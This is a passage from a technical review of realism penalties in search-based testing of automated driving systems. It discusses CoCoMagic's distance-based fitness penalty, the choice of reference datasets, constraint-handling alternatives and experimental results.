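Putze and colleagues drop the units and give positions, speeds and accelerations equal weight, so a difference of 5 m counts the same as a difference of 5 m/s². On a highway, 5 m is a minor difference in position, while 5 m/s² is the difference between steady driving and hard braking. Putze and colleagues see no obvious argument for equal or unequal weights. Javanmardi and colleagues choose the weights according to the use case, and suggest a smaller weight for heading on highways, where it varies little.

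The weights could be based on how much the system responds to each attribute. In discussing what a scenario description should contain, de Gelder and colleagues give the example of the colour of the car ahead, which is relevant only if the system's response depends on it. A tester could apply the same idea to weights by changing one attribute at a time in simulation and measuring the change in behaviour. However, a faulty system may ignore something it should notice. If it drives the same way in rain as in dry weather, this method would give rain no weight, and the distance would no longer reflect whether the weather in a test was realistic. It is safer to have engineers compare a sample of generated scenarios with their nearest recordings and adjust the weights where they disagree with the match.

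### Too many attributes

Each moving object in a CoCoMEGA scenario has a type, three position coordinates, three rotation angles and a speed, so ten moving objects contribute 80 attributes. With that many attributes, the nearest recording is hardly closer to a generated scenario than a typical recording is.

Suppose, as an artificial example, that all attributes are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reference set has 1,000 recordings. With three attributes, the average distance from a random scenario to a recording is 0.66, and the nearest recording is about 0.06 away, less than a tenth of the average. With 80 attributes, the average distance is about 3.6 and the nearest recording is about 2.9 away, only a fifth closer. The many small differences add up to nearly the same total for every pair, so a close match on speed and gap barely changes the distance.

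Real attributes depend on one another, so the loss of contrast is milder than in this example. Cars in the same queue, for instance, have similar speeds and headings. Javanmardi and colleagues divide by the number of attributes inside the square root of their parameter distance, which keeps distances on one scale as scenarios gain attributes but doesn't restore the contrast. Contrast can be restored by removing attributes, for example by ignoring actors too far away to affect the car.

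Testers can check for this problem before running a search. They set aside some of the recordings and measure the distance from each to its nearest neighbour among the remaining recordings, then do the same for scenarios drawn at random from the allowed ranges. If the two groups of distances largely overlap, the measure doesn't separate recorded traffic from random combinations, and a penalty based on it would do little to guide the search.

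## What should the reference set contain?

The distance to the nearest recording is large both for situations that never happen and for real ones that nobody recorded, so both lose fitness. Adding more copies of a common situation barely changes these distances. Testers should therefore judge a source of recordings mainly by which real situations it leaves out.

### How CoCoMagic collects its recordings

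Yousefizadeh and colleagues built CoCoMagic's reference set by running InterFuser, a driving system that combines camera images with laser range measurements, in the open-source simulator CARLA. They saved the situation around the car every five seconds, with a random offset from the start of each route, and limited the number of samples for each combination of route and weather. The runs covered four towns and eight weather conditions, from clear skies to heavy rain. The final set holds about 800 scenarios, drawn at random in equal numbers from each town.

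The method also has a novelty filter, which drops near-duplicates. For the experiment, Yousefizadeh and colleagues report only the five-second interval, the limits and the random draw, so the filter may have had little effect on the final 800.

The scenarios in this reference set are sometimes called "real-world execution scenarios", but they come from the CARLA simulator, whose software moves the other cars and pedestrians. A test close to this set therefore resembles CARLA traffic, which may or may not resemble traffic on a real street. The set is good enough for an experiment on whether a penalty makes tests more similar to a given collection, but a team deciding whether to release a car needs road recordings.

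### Ordinary traffic

*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes drone recordings of 110,000 vehicles at six highway sites near Cologne, Germany. Drivers hardly notice a drone, whereas they may react to a test car covered in sensors or mistake a roadside camera for a speed trap. But drones need daylight and calm weather, so the team filmed only between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on sunny, windless days.

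Suppose a tester uses highD with the heterogeneous distance and the settings from the earlier example, where mismatched weather counts as 0.5. A rainy test that otherwise matches a recording is then 0.5 away from it, as far as if another car's speed were off by 40 km/h. If the threshold is below 0.5, every rainy test loses fitness and the search drifts towards dry roads, where cars stop more easily. Engineers might then take the lack of failures in rain as evidence that the system handles rain well. Leaving weather out of the distance would remove this bias, but the search would then have no penalty for absurd weather.

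Reference data can also lack slow traffic. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) used highD to build tests for the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which at the time covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and found that highD mainly contains faster driving. A penalty based on highD would push the search away from the speeds at which such a system operates.

The most serious omission is near-crashes, because they are rare in ordinary traffic. *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) draws on the 100-Car study, which recorded about 2 million miles of everyday American driving. The study logged 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, defined as conflicts that called for a quick, severe evasive manoeuvre. Near-crashes therefore occurred about once every 57 hours of driving. If snapshots were taken every five seconds and each near-crash appeared in only one,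 about one snapshot in 40,000 would show a near-crash, and a random set of 800 would have a 2% chance of including any. The vehicles in highD drove for 447 hours in total, so at the same rate they would have had about eight near-crashes.

A manual check of highD tracks supports a low figure. In *Highway traffic data*, Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2019) examined the 36 vehicle tracks whose time to collision fell to 0.8 seconds or less. Five were recognition errors, and in two a vehicle from the next lane was partly in the way. The other 29 were lane changes, in which the two vehicles were often not about to collide because their paths no longer overlapped at the critical moment.

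Lane changes can also make the distance to the reference set misleading. Some of the 850 cut-ins in highD have a headway of only about 0.1 seconds, or 2.2 m at 80 km/h. A driver who cuts in that close usually opens the gap again, but if the scenario description omits the lane change, the recording would closely match steady following at 80 km/h and 2 m. The worst case of the braking example would then avoid the penalty.

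Other public datasets have the same shortage. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) notes that most regular driving logs with usable scene data, including nuScenes, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, provide only safe driving. Two recent datasets are meant to address this. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) picks out near-collision events from highD and other sources, such as those with a time to collision under 5 seconds. This makes the events easier to study, but if the reference set already contains all of highD, only events from the other sources could change any nearest distance. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) generates crashes and near-crashes from nuScenes scenes. Adding these would fill the gap, but the penalty would then measure closeness to another generator's output.

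The search can find crashes even if the reference set contains none, because a CoCoMagic scenario describes how a test starts, and a faulty system can crash from an ordinary start. But ordinary traffic lacks the rare actions by other road users that set off crashes, such as very hard braking or a pedestrian stepping out late.

### Crash and incident records

Crash records supply some of these actions, though detailed records lean towards severe crashes. Wu (2026), in *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, compares three sources. The American database CISS covers police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and the German GIDAS covers crashes with injuries. SHRP2, which put recording equipment in more than 3,300 ordinary American cars, contains many minor crashes and very few severe ones. Wu concludes that none of the three is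 sufficient alone.

These records contain behaviour that a designer might reject as implausible. In about 9% of the rear-end crashes in Wu's weighted data, both cars were stopped until the driver behind accelerated into the car in front.

The harder problem is that many crash records lack the positions and speeds needed to calculate a distance. Of 1,125 rear-end crashes in CISS, only 113 have recorder data from both vehicles. The detailed GIDAS files include vehicle paths, but investigators reconstructed these, so they partly reflect the assumptions in the reconstruction software. Wu describes a rear-end crash with 12 numbers, which had to be assembled from several sources. Two partial reference sets cover nine of them, and the other three come from separate distributions.

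Written crash reports lose even more when they are converted into simulator scenarios. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, began with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Dropping reports with redacted narratives left 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements. Of these, 214 happened at intersections, one in a traffic circle and nine in work zones. Only 14 of the 25 permitted combinations of road type, work zone and the two vehicles' movements occurred, and one combination accounted for 104 crashes.

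A language model then rewrote the narratives to suit the simulator. When a report contained nothing useful about the crash, the model invented a plausible one. Parashar and Fan use the results as tests, which is reasonable because a test can use a crash that never happened. But an invented crash in a reference set would make every similar test look realistic.

Testers can also discard variety that the records do contain. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) started from 143 filmed crashes and built its test scenario from the most common value in each category. The resulting scenario had clear weather and daylight, the same conditions as in highD.

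### Logs from the deployed fleet

Fleet logs come closest to operating conditions because they record the system on its own routes, at its own hours and in the traffic it meets. They leave out conditions the operator avoids, such as snow if the cars stay in the depot when it snows. They are also difficult for outsiders to obtain. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) examines the barriers that keep driving companies from sharing safety-critical data.

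Vehicles that save only unusual moments introduce a further bias. In *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020), the recorder saved an event when the car braked at 1.5 m/s², accelerated sideways at 1 m/s², or came within 3 seconds of a collision with the vehicle ahead. After a manual check of the videos, 30 days of driving yielded 3,374 near-crashes, including one real crash. Braking at 1.5 m/s² is half as hard as the gentlest braking in the American emergency-braking test, so many of these events were probably much milder than those in the 100-Car study. A tester who pools near-crashes from different sources should first check how each source defines them.

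A trigger also depends on the car detecting the danger. If an automated car fails to detect a pedestrian, it doesn't brake or calculate a time to collision, and the recorder may save nothing. Saving extra snapshots at fixed intervals, as CoCoMagic does, would record some of these situations.

Omissions from the reference set do the most harm, so it is better to pool ordinary traffic, crash records and fleet logs than to choose among them. The tester should label each recording with its source so that an engineer can see whether a failure resembles everyday driving or a reconstructed crash, and can remove crashes that nobody could have avoided.

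### What removing duplicates does

Suppose a log holds 10,000 snapshots. In 6,000 of them the car is waiting at a red light, and in one a pedestrian runs across a fast road. A novelty filter might keep 20 of the red-light snapshots and the one with the pedestrian. Both situations are still represented, but the ratio of red lights to pedestrians has fallen from 6,000 to 1 to only 20 to 1, and the original ratio can't be recovered from the filtered set.

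The loss hardly changes the penalty, but it affects other uses of the set. Seeding, which starts the search from recorded scenarios, would pick the running pedestrian as often as any one version of the red light. Engineers could not use the set to rank failures by how often they might occur. A simple remedy is to store, with each recording the filter keeps, a count of the snapshots it represents.

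Counts from a dataset are reliable only if its sampling is representative. Trucks make up 23% of the vehicles in highD but 13.3% at a traffic counter close to one of the sites, and Kruber and colleagues could attribute only part of the difference to the time of day. Wu corrects a similar bias by taking the distribution of crash severity in SHRP2 as the standard and weighting each crash from the other databases by how many SHRP2 crashes it resembles, and how closely.

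The filter can also leave small gaps in the set. If it drops any situation within 0.3 of one already in the set, but the penalty begins at 0.2, an exact replay of a dropped recording may lose fitness. When the filter and the penalty use the same distance measure, the filter's cut-off should be no larger than the penalty threshold.

Errors are a bigger concern, because a faulty recording looks new and a filter that selects for novelty may keep it. Kruber and colleagues discarded 75 of about 110,500 highD tracks, many of them stationary vehicles that the software recorded as rolling backwards. If a filter reduced the data to 1,000 tracks and kept all 75, the share of faulty tracks would rise from 0.07% to 7.5%. Testers should therefore clean the data before filtering it.

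### How large should the set be?

With 800 independent snapshots, the chance of missing a situation that occurs in one of every 1,000 is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or 45%. Cutting it to 5% takes about 3,000 snapshots, and more if they come from the same route, because those resemble each other. Comparing a test with a few thousand snapshots, each a short list, takes very little time next to simulating it, which took about two minutes per test case in CoCoMagic. Computing time is therefore no reason to stop at 800.

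Size alone won't make the set dense, however. If the attributes vary independently, halving the typical distance to the nearest recording takes 8 times as many recordings with three attributes and 1,024 times as many with ten. A set of 800 would have to grow to 6,400 recordings in the first case and about 820,000 in the second. Looking for missing conditions and recording those takes less effort.

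A coverage score can show how much of a body of driving data a set of scenarios captures, but not whether the data itself is complete. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) measures coverage in this way and reports that, for more than 200,000 scenarios taken from highD, it could reach 100% under certain conditions. However, highD contains no rain, so scenarios that fully cover it still leave rain out. The paper leaves the completeness of the driving data to future research.

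### Old recordings and new cities

Yousefizadeh and colleagues favour recent recordings because a system's surroundings change. The system changes too, and its driving affects the situations it meets. If an update makes the car pull out into smaller gaps, it will meet closer traffic than the old version recorded, and the penalty will treat that traffic as unrealistic. Recordings from the new version's first drives should therefore be added to the set quickly. Engineers can delete recordings of conditions that no longer exist, such as the old layout of a rebuilt junction, but deleting everything older than a year could remove the only recording of a rare event.

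Moving a system to a new city is an extreme change in operating conditions. Yousefizadeh and colleagues give the example of a system that developers trained mainly in suburbs and then adapted to dense urban traffic. Using a suburban reference set would penalise the crowded, complex intersections that the update is meant to handle.

Highways also differ a lot. Krajewski and colleagues compared highD with NGSIM, which was recorded on two Californian highways in 2005 and 2006. Trucks made up 3% of the vehicles in NGSIM, and drivers changed lanes more than four times as often as in highD. No vehicle in NGSIM averaged more than 75 km/h, despite a limit of 105 km/h, whereas cars in highD typically drove at around 120 km/h. Heavy congestion and wider roads in California explain some of the difference, so it isn't purely a difference between countries. Still, a realism penalty based on NGSIM would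 penalize normal German highway driving.

Before the system has driven in the new city, the team can record a small sample of traffic there with human-driven cars or a drone and measure each snapshot's distance to the old reference set. If 30% of the snapshots lie beyond the threshold, the penalty would treat that real traffic as unrealistic, and the team should add local recordings before relying on the search.

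## How does the penalty steer the search?

The penalty lowers the fitness of tests far from the reference set, so the search is less likely to breed new tests from them, even if their failures are severe. Yousefizadeh and colleagues use the penalty in CoCoMagic, which searches for differences between two versions of the same driving system.

### What CoCoMagic looks for

Developers update driving systems often, and an update can break behaviour that was correct. Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared the original InterFuser with a version they retrained on newly collected data.

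A difference between two versions doesn't show which one is better, and it is often hard to say how fast a car should drive in a given scene. It is easier to say how its speed should change when the scene changes. For example, the car should slow down if a pedestrian appears in front of it. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. The same idea works for ordinary software, where someone who doesn't know the sine of x can still check that a program gives the same sine for x and x + 2π.

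Each CoCoMagic test is therefore a pair of scenarios. The tool perturbs a source scenario, for example by adding a pedestrian or changing the weather from sunny to rainy, to produce a follow-up scenario. The experiments used 11 relations from earlier studies. Five require the car to slow down, and six require its steering to stay the same, for example when the obstacle it is avoiding changes size. Such relations can reveal faults that cause no crash. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, which tests a single version, gives the example of a car that brakes abruptly for a vehicle far ahead.

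CoCoMagic simulates both scenarios with both versions and measures how far each version departs from the relation. If E is the extent of this violation, the raw fitness of the pair is

F = | max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0) |.

A negative E means the version satisfied the relation, so E counts as zero. In one test, the perturbation put a pedestrian on a crosswalk and added rain. The original version stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian. The retrained version's violation was 1.14, so the fitness was also 1.14.

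If both versions had passed equally close to the pedestrian, the fitness would have been zero, so this search can miss a serious defect that the versions share. The fitness is also the same for an improvement as for an equally large degradation, so engineers have to check which one the search has found.

### One generation of the search

CoCoMagic keeps scenarios and perturbations in two separate populations of five, because searching each one separately is easier than searching all their attributes at once. In each generation, the tool goes through these steps:

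1. It combines scenarios and perturbations into pairs and simulates any pair it has not tested before.
2. It stores each pair with its raw fitness in an archive of results.
3. It lowers the fitness of pairs whose dissimilarity exceeds the threshold θ.
4. It gives each scenario and each perturbation the highest fitness of any pair it belonged to.
5. It breeds new scenarios from the fittest scenarios, and new perturbations from the fittest perturbations.

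The fourth step lets a perturbation keep full credit for exposing a difference, even if it does so in only one scenario. Two more archives of three members each carry fit and varied scenarios and perturbations into the next generation. The search stops after about 500 tests.

The scores can also vary by chance, because the simulator doesn't behave identically every time. When a violation exceeds 0.2, CoCoMagic runs the test twice more and takes the median. In the main configuration, this check removed 53 of 412 apparent differences.

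### The penalty formula

Written as a formula, the dissimilarity of a pair is

D = min dist(i, j), with i either the source or the follow-up scenario and j any recording in the reference set.

Up to θ, the fitness stays as it is. Beyond θ, it becomes

F / exp(c(D − θ)),

where c is the penalty strength. Yousefizadeh and colleagues set c to 6.66 after pilot runs. The fitness then halves for every ln(2)/6.66 = 0.104 beyond the threshold. For a pair with a raw fitness of 1.5, the formula gives these values:

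| Distance beyond θ | Fitness divided by | Penalised fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 3.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 7.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 27.9 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 781 | 0.002 |

The penalty is steep. With speeds scaled over 0 to 80 km/h, as in the earlier distance example, a difference of 0.104 is about 8 km/h in one car's speed when everything else matches. Moving further from the recordings is worthwhile only where the raw fitness at least doubles with each additional 0.104 of distance. When Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared search methods, raw fitness reached 3.80. A pair with that score that was more than 0.14 beyond θ would rank below an unpenalised pair with a score of 1.5.

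Below the threshold θ, being closer to a recording does not improve a test's fitness. Since failures often become more severe towards extreme values, as in the braking example, the fittest tests will tend to gather at θ or just past it. The tester's choice of θ therefore largely determines how realistic the tests are, while c determines how strictly the search keeps to that limit.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues don't give their value of θ, but they found that penalising about 60–70% of the candidates in each generation worked well. That share depends on the population as well as on θ. If a search starts close to the recordings, penalising 65% of the candidates may require a very low θ, which would penalise tests that closely resemble real traffic. It is safer to start with a θ that covers 95% of the nearest-neighbour distances measured for the held-back recordings in the earlier check of the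 distance measure. The tester can then use the penalised share as a check.

The exponential form comes from *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (2024), which tests controllers for a small drone, an engine and a light aircraft. Its penalty applies to control error, the average gap between what the controller was told to do and what the machine did. A large error means the test was too hard, which the researchers call a trivial failure. For the drone, which should reach a position to within centimetres, they set the threshold at 0.15 m. To choose the penalty's constants, they ran the search with several values and kept those that gave the largest violations while the control error stayed below the threshold. Testers could choose c in the same way.

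The text of that paper describes a penalty only above the threshold, but the printed formula has no cut-off there. A tester who copied the formula to keep scenarios realistic would be rewarding closeness to the recordings, which would push the search towards reproducing them. With θ at 0.5 and c at 6.66, a pair containing an exact copy of a recording would have its fitness multiplied by 28.

### Only one scenario in the pair has to be close

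Because D is the smaller of the two distances, perturbing the source scenario can never raise D above the source's own distance. Suppose θ is 0.5, the source is 0.1 from a recording and the follow-up is 1.4 from one. D is then 0.1, which is below θ, so the pair keeps its full fitness. If D were the larger distance instead, the formula would divide the fitness by about 400.

Dangerous behaviour often occurs in the follow-up scenario, so engineers need to know whether that scenario is realistic before they can judge whether the behaviour could happen in service. In the crosswalk test, the source scenario was a drive through an intersection in clear weather, and the retrained version became dangerous only after the perturbation added a pedestrian and rain.

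Yousefizadeh and colleagues chose the smaller distance so that every test stays close to at least one recorded situation. They also keep each change within an allowed range, but a perturbation that makes several changes at once can still produce an odd combination.

Requiring both scenarios to be close also has a drawback, because it can penalise the changes that the relations call for. In the earlier distance example, a pedestrian who was missing from the recording added 0.8 to the distance when everything else matched. With θ at 0.5, that alone would cut the fitness to about a seventh of its value, unless another recording had a pedestrian in a similar position. A reasonable compromise is to give the follow-up scenario a looser threshold.

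### Distant failures stay in the results

The penalty affects breeding, but the archive of results keeps the raw fitness. A severe difference far from the recordings will probably have few descendants, yet engineers can still find it in the output. Keeping it is sensible because the reference set may lack that situation and the tool has already used the computing time. But it means the output isn't limited to realistic tests. The tester should store each pair's dissimilarity next to its raw fitness so that engineers can sort by either.

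CoCoMagic applies the penalty after the simulation, although it could calculate D beforehand from the scenario descriptions. If 65% of 500 tests lie beyond θ, the search uses 325 of them on penalised pairs. Some of these pairs have no realistic chance of being selected as parents, because at a distance of 1 beyond θ, even a raw fitness of 3.80 shrinks to 0.005. Skipping them would leave more simulations for closer pairs, but the archive would lose any failures in the skipped pairs.

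### Rejecting distant tests

An alternative is to reject every test beyond θ. *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods* (Michalewicz) describes rejection as the simplest way to handle candidates that break a constraint, and the field calls it the death penalty. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) lists its drawbacks: the search gains no information from rejected candidates, the population may lack variety, and the method uses many evaluations.

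The last drawback matters less here, because the tester can reject a distant scenario without simulating it. The bigger problem is that if all the random scenarios in the first generation lie beyond θ, rejection leaves none to breed from. The exponential penalty still ranks them. Of two equally severe pairs that are 1.5 and 2.0 beyond the threshold, the closer one scores 28 times as high, so the population moves towards the recordings.

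Rejection can also trap the search in one part of the reference set. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, warns that a heavy penalty has this effect when the permitted regions are separate. Suppose the recordings show queues at 10 km/h and free traffic at 80 km/h, with nothing in between. A search that starts in the queues would reject every intermediate step, so it could reach the free traffic only in one large jump.

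Rejection suits exact limits. CoCoMagic discards scenarios with overlapping objects because the simulator can't run them, and it doesn't count them towards the budget. Testers could treat physically impossible motion the same way. Realism has no exact limit, so a test just beyond θ is hardly less realistic than one just inside it.

Rahimi and colleagues describe a milder method called feasibility rules. When the rules are applied to realism, a test within θ always ranks above one beyond it. Tests beyond θ are ranked by distance, closest first, and tests within θ by severity, most severe first. The tester doesn't need to choose c, and the search can start from distant scenarios. The exponential penalty approaches these rules as c grows. The rules' main weakness is premature convergence, in which the population settles on one kind of solution too early.

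### Subtracting a weighted distance

Many evolutionary algorithms subtract a penalty from the fitness instead of dividing by one. For realism, the formula would be

F − w(D − θ)

beyond the threshold, where w is a weight. *Exploring Constraint Handling Techniques in Real-world Problems on MOEA/D with Limited Budget* (2020) calls the penalty static if its weight stays the same throughout the search.

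The right weight depends on the units of the fitness. With w at 5, a test 0.1 beyond θ loses 0.5, which is a third of a score of 1.5. If the fitness were a distance of about 20 m, the same 0.5 would hardly matter. Dividing the score removes the same proportion in both cases, so a tester can change the fitness measure without changing c just to suit the new units.

But when the fitness is negative, division raises the score instead of lowering it. In the braking example, scenario C had a smallest gap of 1.1 m, so its fitness is −1.1. Dividing by 1.95 gives about −0.56, which is a better score, so the penalty would push the search away from the recordings. CoCoMagic avoids this because its fitness is never below zero. Its fitness can be zero, though, when both versions obey the relation, and division then leaves it at zero whatever the distance. Subtraction lowers the score in both cases, so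 it is the better choice for a fitness based on minimum distance.

Coello Coello gives the minimum penalty rule for choosing the weight, which sets the penalty just above the level at which a forbidden solution would score best. With a lower penalty, the search wastes time on forbidden solutions. With a much higher one, it avoids the boundary between permitted and forbidden solutions, where the best permitted solution often lies. The best permitted tests are likely to lie there too, since severity often increases with distance from ordinary traffic.

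### Changing the penalty during the search

A search can also strengthen its penalty over time. *Tackling Unit Commitment and Load Dispatch Problems Considering All Constraints* (2019), a paper on scheduling power stations, describes penalties that are almost absent at first and grow over the generations. One such method in Coello Coello's survey multiplies the fitness by exp(−M/T), where M is the size of the violation and T falls as the search proceeds. CoCoMagic's penalty uses the same formula with M = D − θ and T fixed at 0.15.

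The survey also reports a comparison, on two scheduling and cutting problems, of six ways to increase a penalty during the search. The best overall made the penalty proportional to the square of the share of generations completed. If c rose to 6.66 in this way, it would be 0.42 a quarter of the way through the search, and fitness would halve for every 1.67 beyond θ. Halfway through, c would be 1.67 and fitness would halve for every 0.42 beyond θ. The early search could therefore cross gaps between groups of recordings before the penalty pulled it back towards them.

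The drawback is that much of the budget goes to tests far from real operating conditions, which is a problem when there are only 500 tests. Coello Coello also finds that choosing a good schedule is as hard as choosing a good fixed penalty, and that a bad schedule can make the search converge too early on poor solutions.

An adaptive penalty changes according to the search's recent results. In one version that Coello Coello describes, the penalty falls if the best candidate met the constraints in all of the last k generations, and rises if it met them in none. This helps a tester who doesn't know what c should be, although someone still has to choose k and the size of each adjustment. Whenever c changes, the tool has to recalculate the fitness of any pair it carries over from an earlier generation. CoCoMagic's archive of raw scores would make that possible without new simulations.

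### Treating realism as a second objective

Instead of combining severity and realism in one score, the search can keep them apart and look for the best trade-offs. A test belongs to the Pareto front if no other test is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Consider four tests, with θ at 0.3 and c at 6.66:

| Test | Raw fitness | Dissimilarity | Penalised fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
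| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.007 |

Tests 1, 2 and 4 are on the Pareto front. Test 3 is not, because test 2 is both more severe and closer to a recording. The penalty puts test 1 slightly ahead of test 2 and all but eliminates test 4, whereas with the front, engineers choose among the three themselves.

This method needs neither θ nor c, so it suits a team that can't agree in advance on how much realism to demand. But an exact copy of a recording has a dissimilarity of zero, the lowest possible, so it can stay on the front even if the driving system handles it perfectly. Rahimi and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by using the amount of constraint violation as the second objective. If that version were used here, every test within θ would count as equally realistic and only the most severe of them would be on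 the front, but the tester would have to choose θ.

The front also needs a larger population, because with only five scenarios the search can't explore the whole range from mild, familiar tests to severe, distant ones. A single penalised score makes better use of a small budget, provided the tester can justify a threshold.

### Starting from recorded scenarios

Seeding changes where the search begins without changing the fitness function. CoCoMagic can draw its first source scenarios from the reference set instead of generating them at random, so they all start with a dissimilarity of zero. The first perturbations are still random.

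Seeding starts the search from recorded scenarios but does not keep it close to them. Crossover can combine the weather from one recording with the traffic from another, and each mutation can take a scenario further away. Seeding suits short searches, which may end before they drift far. In longer searches, the penalty can limit the drift. CoCoMagic uses both methods, and Yousefizadeh and colleagues found that seeding alone kept tests closer to the recordings than the penalty alone did.

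Seeding also preserves the speed and route of the car under test, which the penalty can't keep realistic because the distance ignores them. CoCoMagic's crossover and mutation of scenarios don't alter the car's speed or route, so the descendants of a seeded scenario keep both even as the surrounding traffic changes. However, some perturbations can still change the car's speed or position in the follow-up scenario.

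The choice of seed recordings can strongly affect what a short search finds. A population of five uses at most five of the roughly 800 recordings, and those five may not include a pedestrian or heavy rain. Repeating the search with other random seeds helps, but ten runs still use at most 50 recordings. Testers can cover more situations by grouping the recordings, for example into intersections, queues and night driving, and taking the seed recordings for each run from different groups.

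## What does the penalty gain, and what does it cost?

A dissimilarity penalty should bring tests closer to the recordings, but the search may find fewer or milder failures. Yousefizadeh and colleagues measured both effects by running CoCoMagic with and without the penalty and seeding.

### Four versions of the same search

Each of the four combinations had ten runs, each with a budget of 500 simulations. Every run compared the original InterFuser with the retrained version in CARLA, using the five relations that require the car to slow down.

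| Version of the search | Average distance to the nearest recording | Change in distinct failures | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.94 | – | 1.41 |
| Penalty only | 2.73 | −4% | 1.35 |
| Seeding only | 1.89 | −21% | 1.20 |
| Both | 1.55 | −34% | 0.91 |

Severity is the average raw fitness of tests that scored at least 0.1. A failure here is any difference between the two versions of InterFuser, whether it is an improvement or a regression.

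Seeding alone cut the average distance by 36%, compared with 7% for the penalty alone. Even with both, the tests were far from copies of recordings. In the distance formula, an attribute that is off by half its range adds 0.25 to the sum of squares, so a distance of 1.55 is equivalent to about ten such attributes, and a distance of 2.94 to about 35.

Only the last fall in severity, from 1.41 to 0.91, is statistically significant. The p-value is about 0.07 for seeding alone and about 0.42 for the penalty alone. Yousefizadeh and colleagues call the effect of either one alone negligible, which is too strong for seeding, because a real 15% fall in severity could easily produce a p-value of 0.07 with only ten runs of each version.

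Combining the penalty with seeded starts reduces severity and the number of distinct failures more than their separate effects suggest. If those effects multiplied, average severity would have fallen to about 1.15 and the number of distinct failures by 24%. Instead, severity fell to 0.91 and failures by 34%. The combination also brought the tests closer to real conditions than expected, to a distance of 1.55 instead of 1.75, but the extra loss of severity was large. The penalty reduced distance by 0.21 and severity by 0.06 with random starts, compared with 0.34 and 0.29 with seeded starts. Yousefizadeh and colleagues think the combination keeps the search so close to ordinary driving that it rarely reaches the unusual situations where the two versions differ most. Ten runs are too few to say exactly how large these extra losses are.

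The penalty alone lowers severity far less than a good search method raises it. In a separate comparison, which left out differences below 0.25, the penalised search without seeding had an average severity of 1.55, compared with 1.11 for random testing and 1.01 for an ordinary single-population genetic algorithm.

### What counts as a distinct failure?

The number of distinct failures is a rough measure of coverage. A test counts only if its severity exceeds a threshold and it is at least a minimum distance from every other counted test. Suppose a search finds four failures with severities of 2.1, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8. The first two are 0.5 apart, and all other pairs are more than 2 apart. With a severity threshold of 1.0 and a minimum distance of 1.6, the count is two, because the fourth failure is too mild and the first two count as one. With a minimum distance of 0.4, the count rises to three.

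Because the result depends heavily on these settings, Yousefizadeh and colleagues used six severity thresholds from 1.0 to 2.3 and 11 minimum distances from 0 to 4. The percentages in the table summarise all of them, which hides some variation. At severity thresholds up to 1.5, the penalty alone gave slightly more distinct failures than the plain search when the minimum distance was small. From 1.8 upwards it gave slightly fewer, so the penalty seems to have replaced a few severe differences with milder ones. The seeded searches found fewer failures overall, but their counts fell less as the minimum distance rose, probably because the recordings they started from were already very different from one another.

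The p-values for these counts look far too small for ten runs. A two-sided rank test of ten runs against ten can't give a p-value below about 1 in 92,000, even if every run of one search beats every run of the other. The published value for seeding alone is below 10⁻³⁴. The calculation probably treated the counts at all 66 combinations of settings as separate evidence, although they come from the same runs. The falls of 21% and 34% are still large enough to take seriously, but the 4% fall, with a p-value of 0.028, may be due to chance.

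Distinct failures can come from the same defect. A car that brakes too late may hit a pedestrian in the rain and a truck in sunshine, and these would count as two failures.

The count can also fall because the penalty is working as intended, steering the search away from failures far from the recordings. A tester therefore needs to know how many distinct failures the search finds close to the recordings. The published results don't count close and distant failures separately, but they show that the search with both penalty and seeding finds 66 distinct failures for every 100 that the plain search finds. If 20 of those 100 are close to a recording, then more than 20 of the 66, or about 30%, must be close for the combination to find more close failures than the plain search. This seems likely because the average distance nearly halved, but an average can fall without much change in the number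 of close failures.

### Why did the penalty alone change so little?

Yousefizadeh and colleagues did not test why the penalty had so little effect without seeding. The reasons that follow are inferences from their set-up.

The runs were probably too short to test the penalty properly. The penalty works only through breeding, so it can't affect the first generation, and the simulation budget allowed few later ones. Each pair of scenarios uses up to four simulations from that budget, because both versions of InterFuser drive both scenarios. A check for false alarms lists 1,068 pairs for the penalised search without seeding, or about 107 per run if they come from the ten runs. The first generation uses 25 pairs and each later one can add about 30, so on this estimate a run could end after four generations.

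Random scenarios also start far from the recordings, whereas seeded scenarios start with every attribute correct. Each mutation closes little of a random scenario's gap. At a distance of 2.94, the squared differences add up to about 8.6, so perfectly correcting one attribute that was off by half its range reduces the distance only to 2.90.

The threshold θ may also have been lenient. If the penalty applied to the recommended 60–70% of candidates, the other 30–40% lost no fitness, even though the average distance was 2.73. In that case θ was probably not far below 2.73, and tests already within θ gain no fitness by moving closer.

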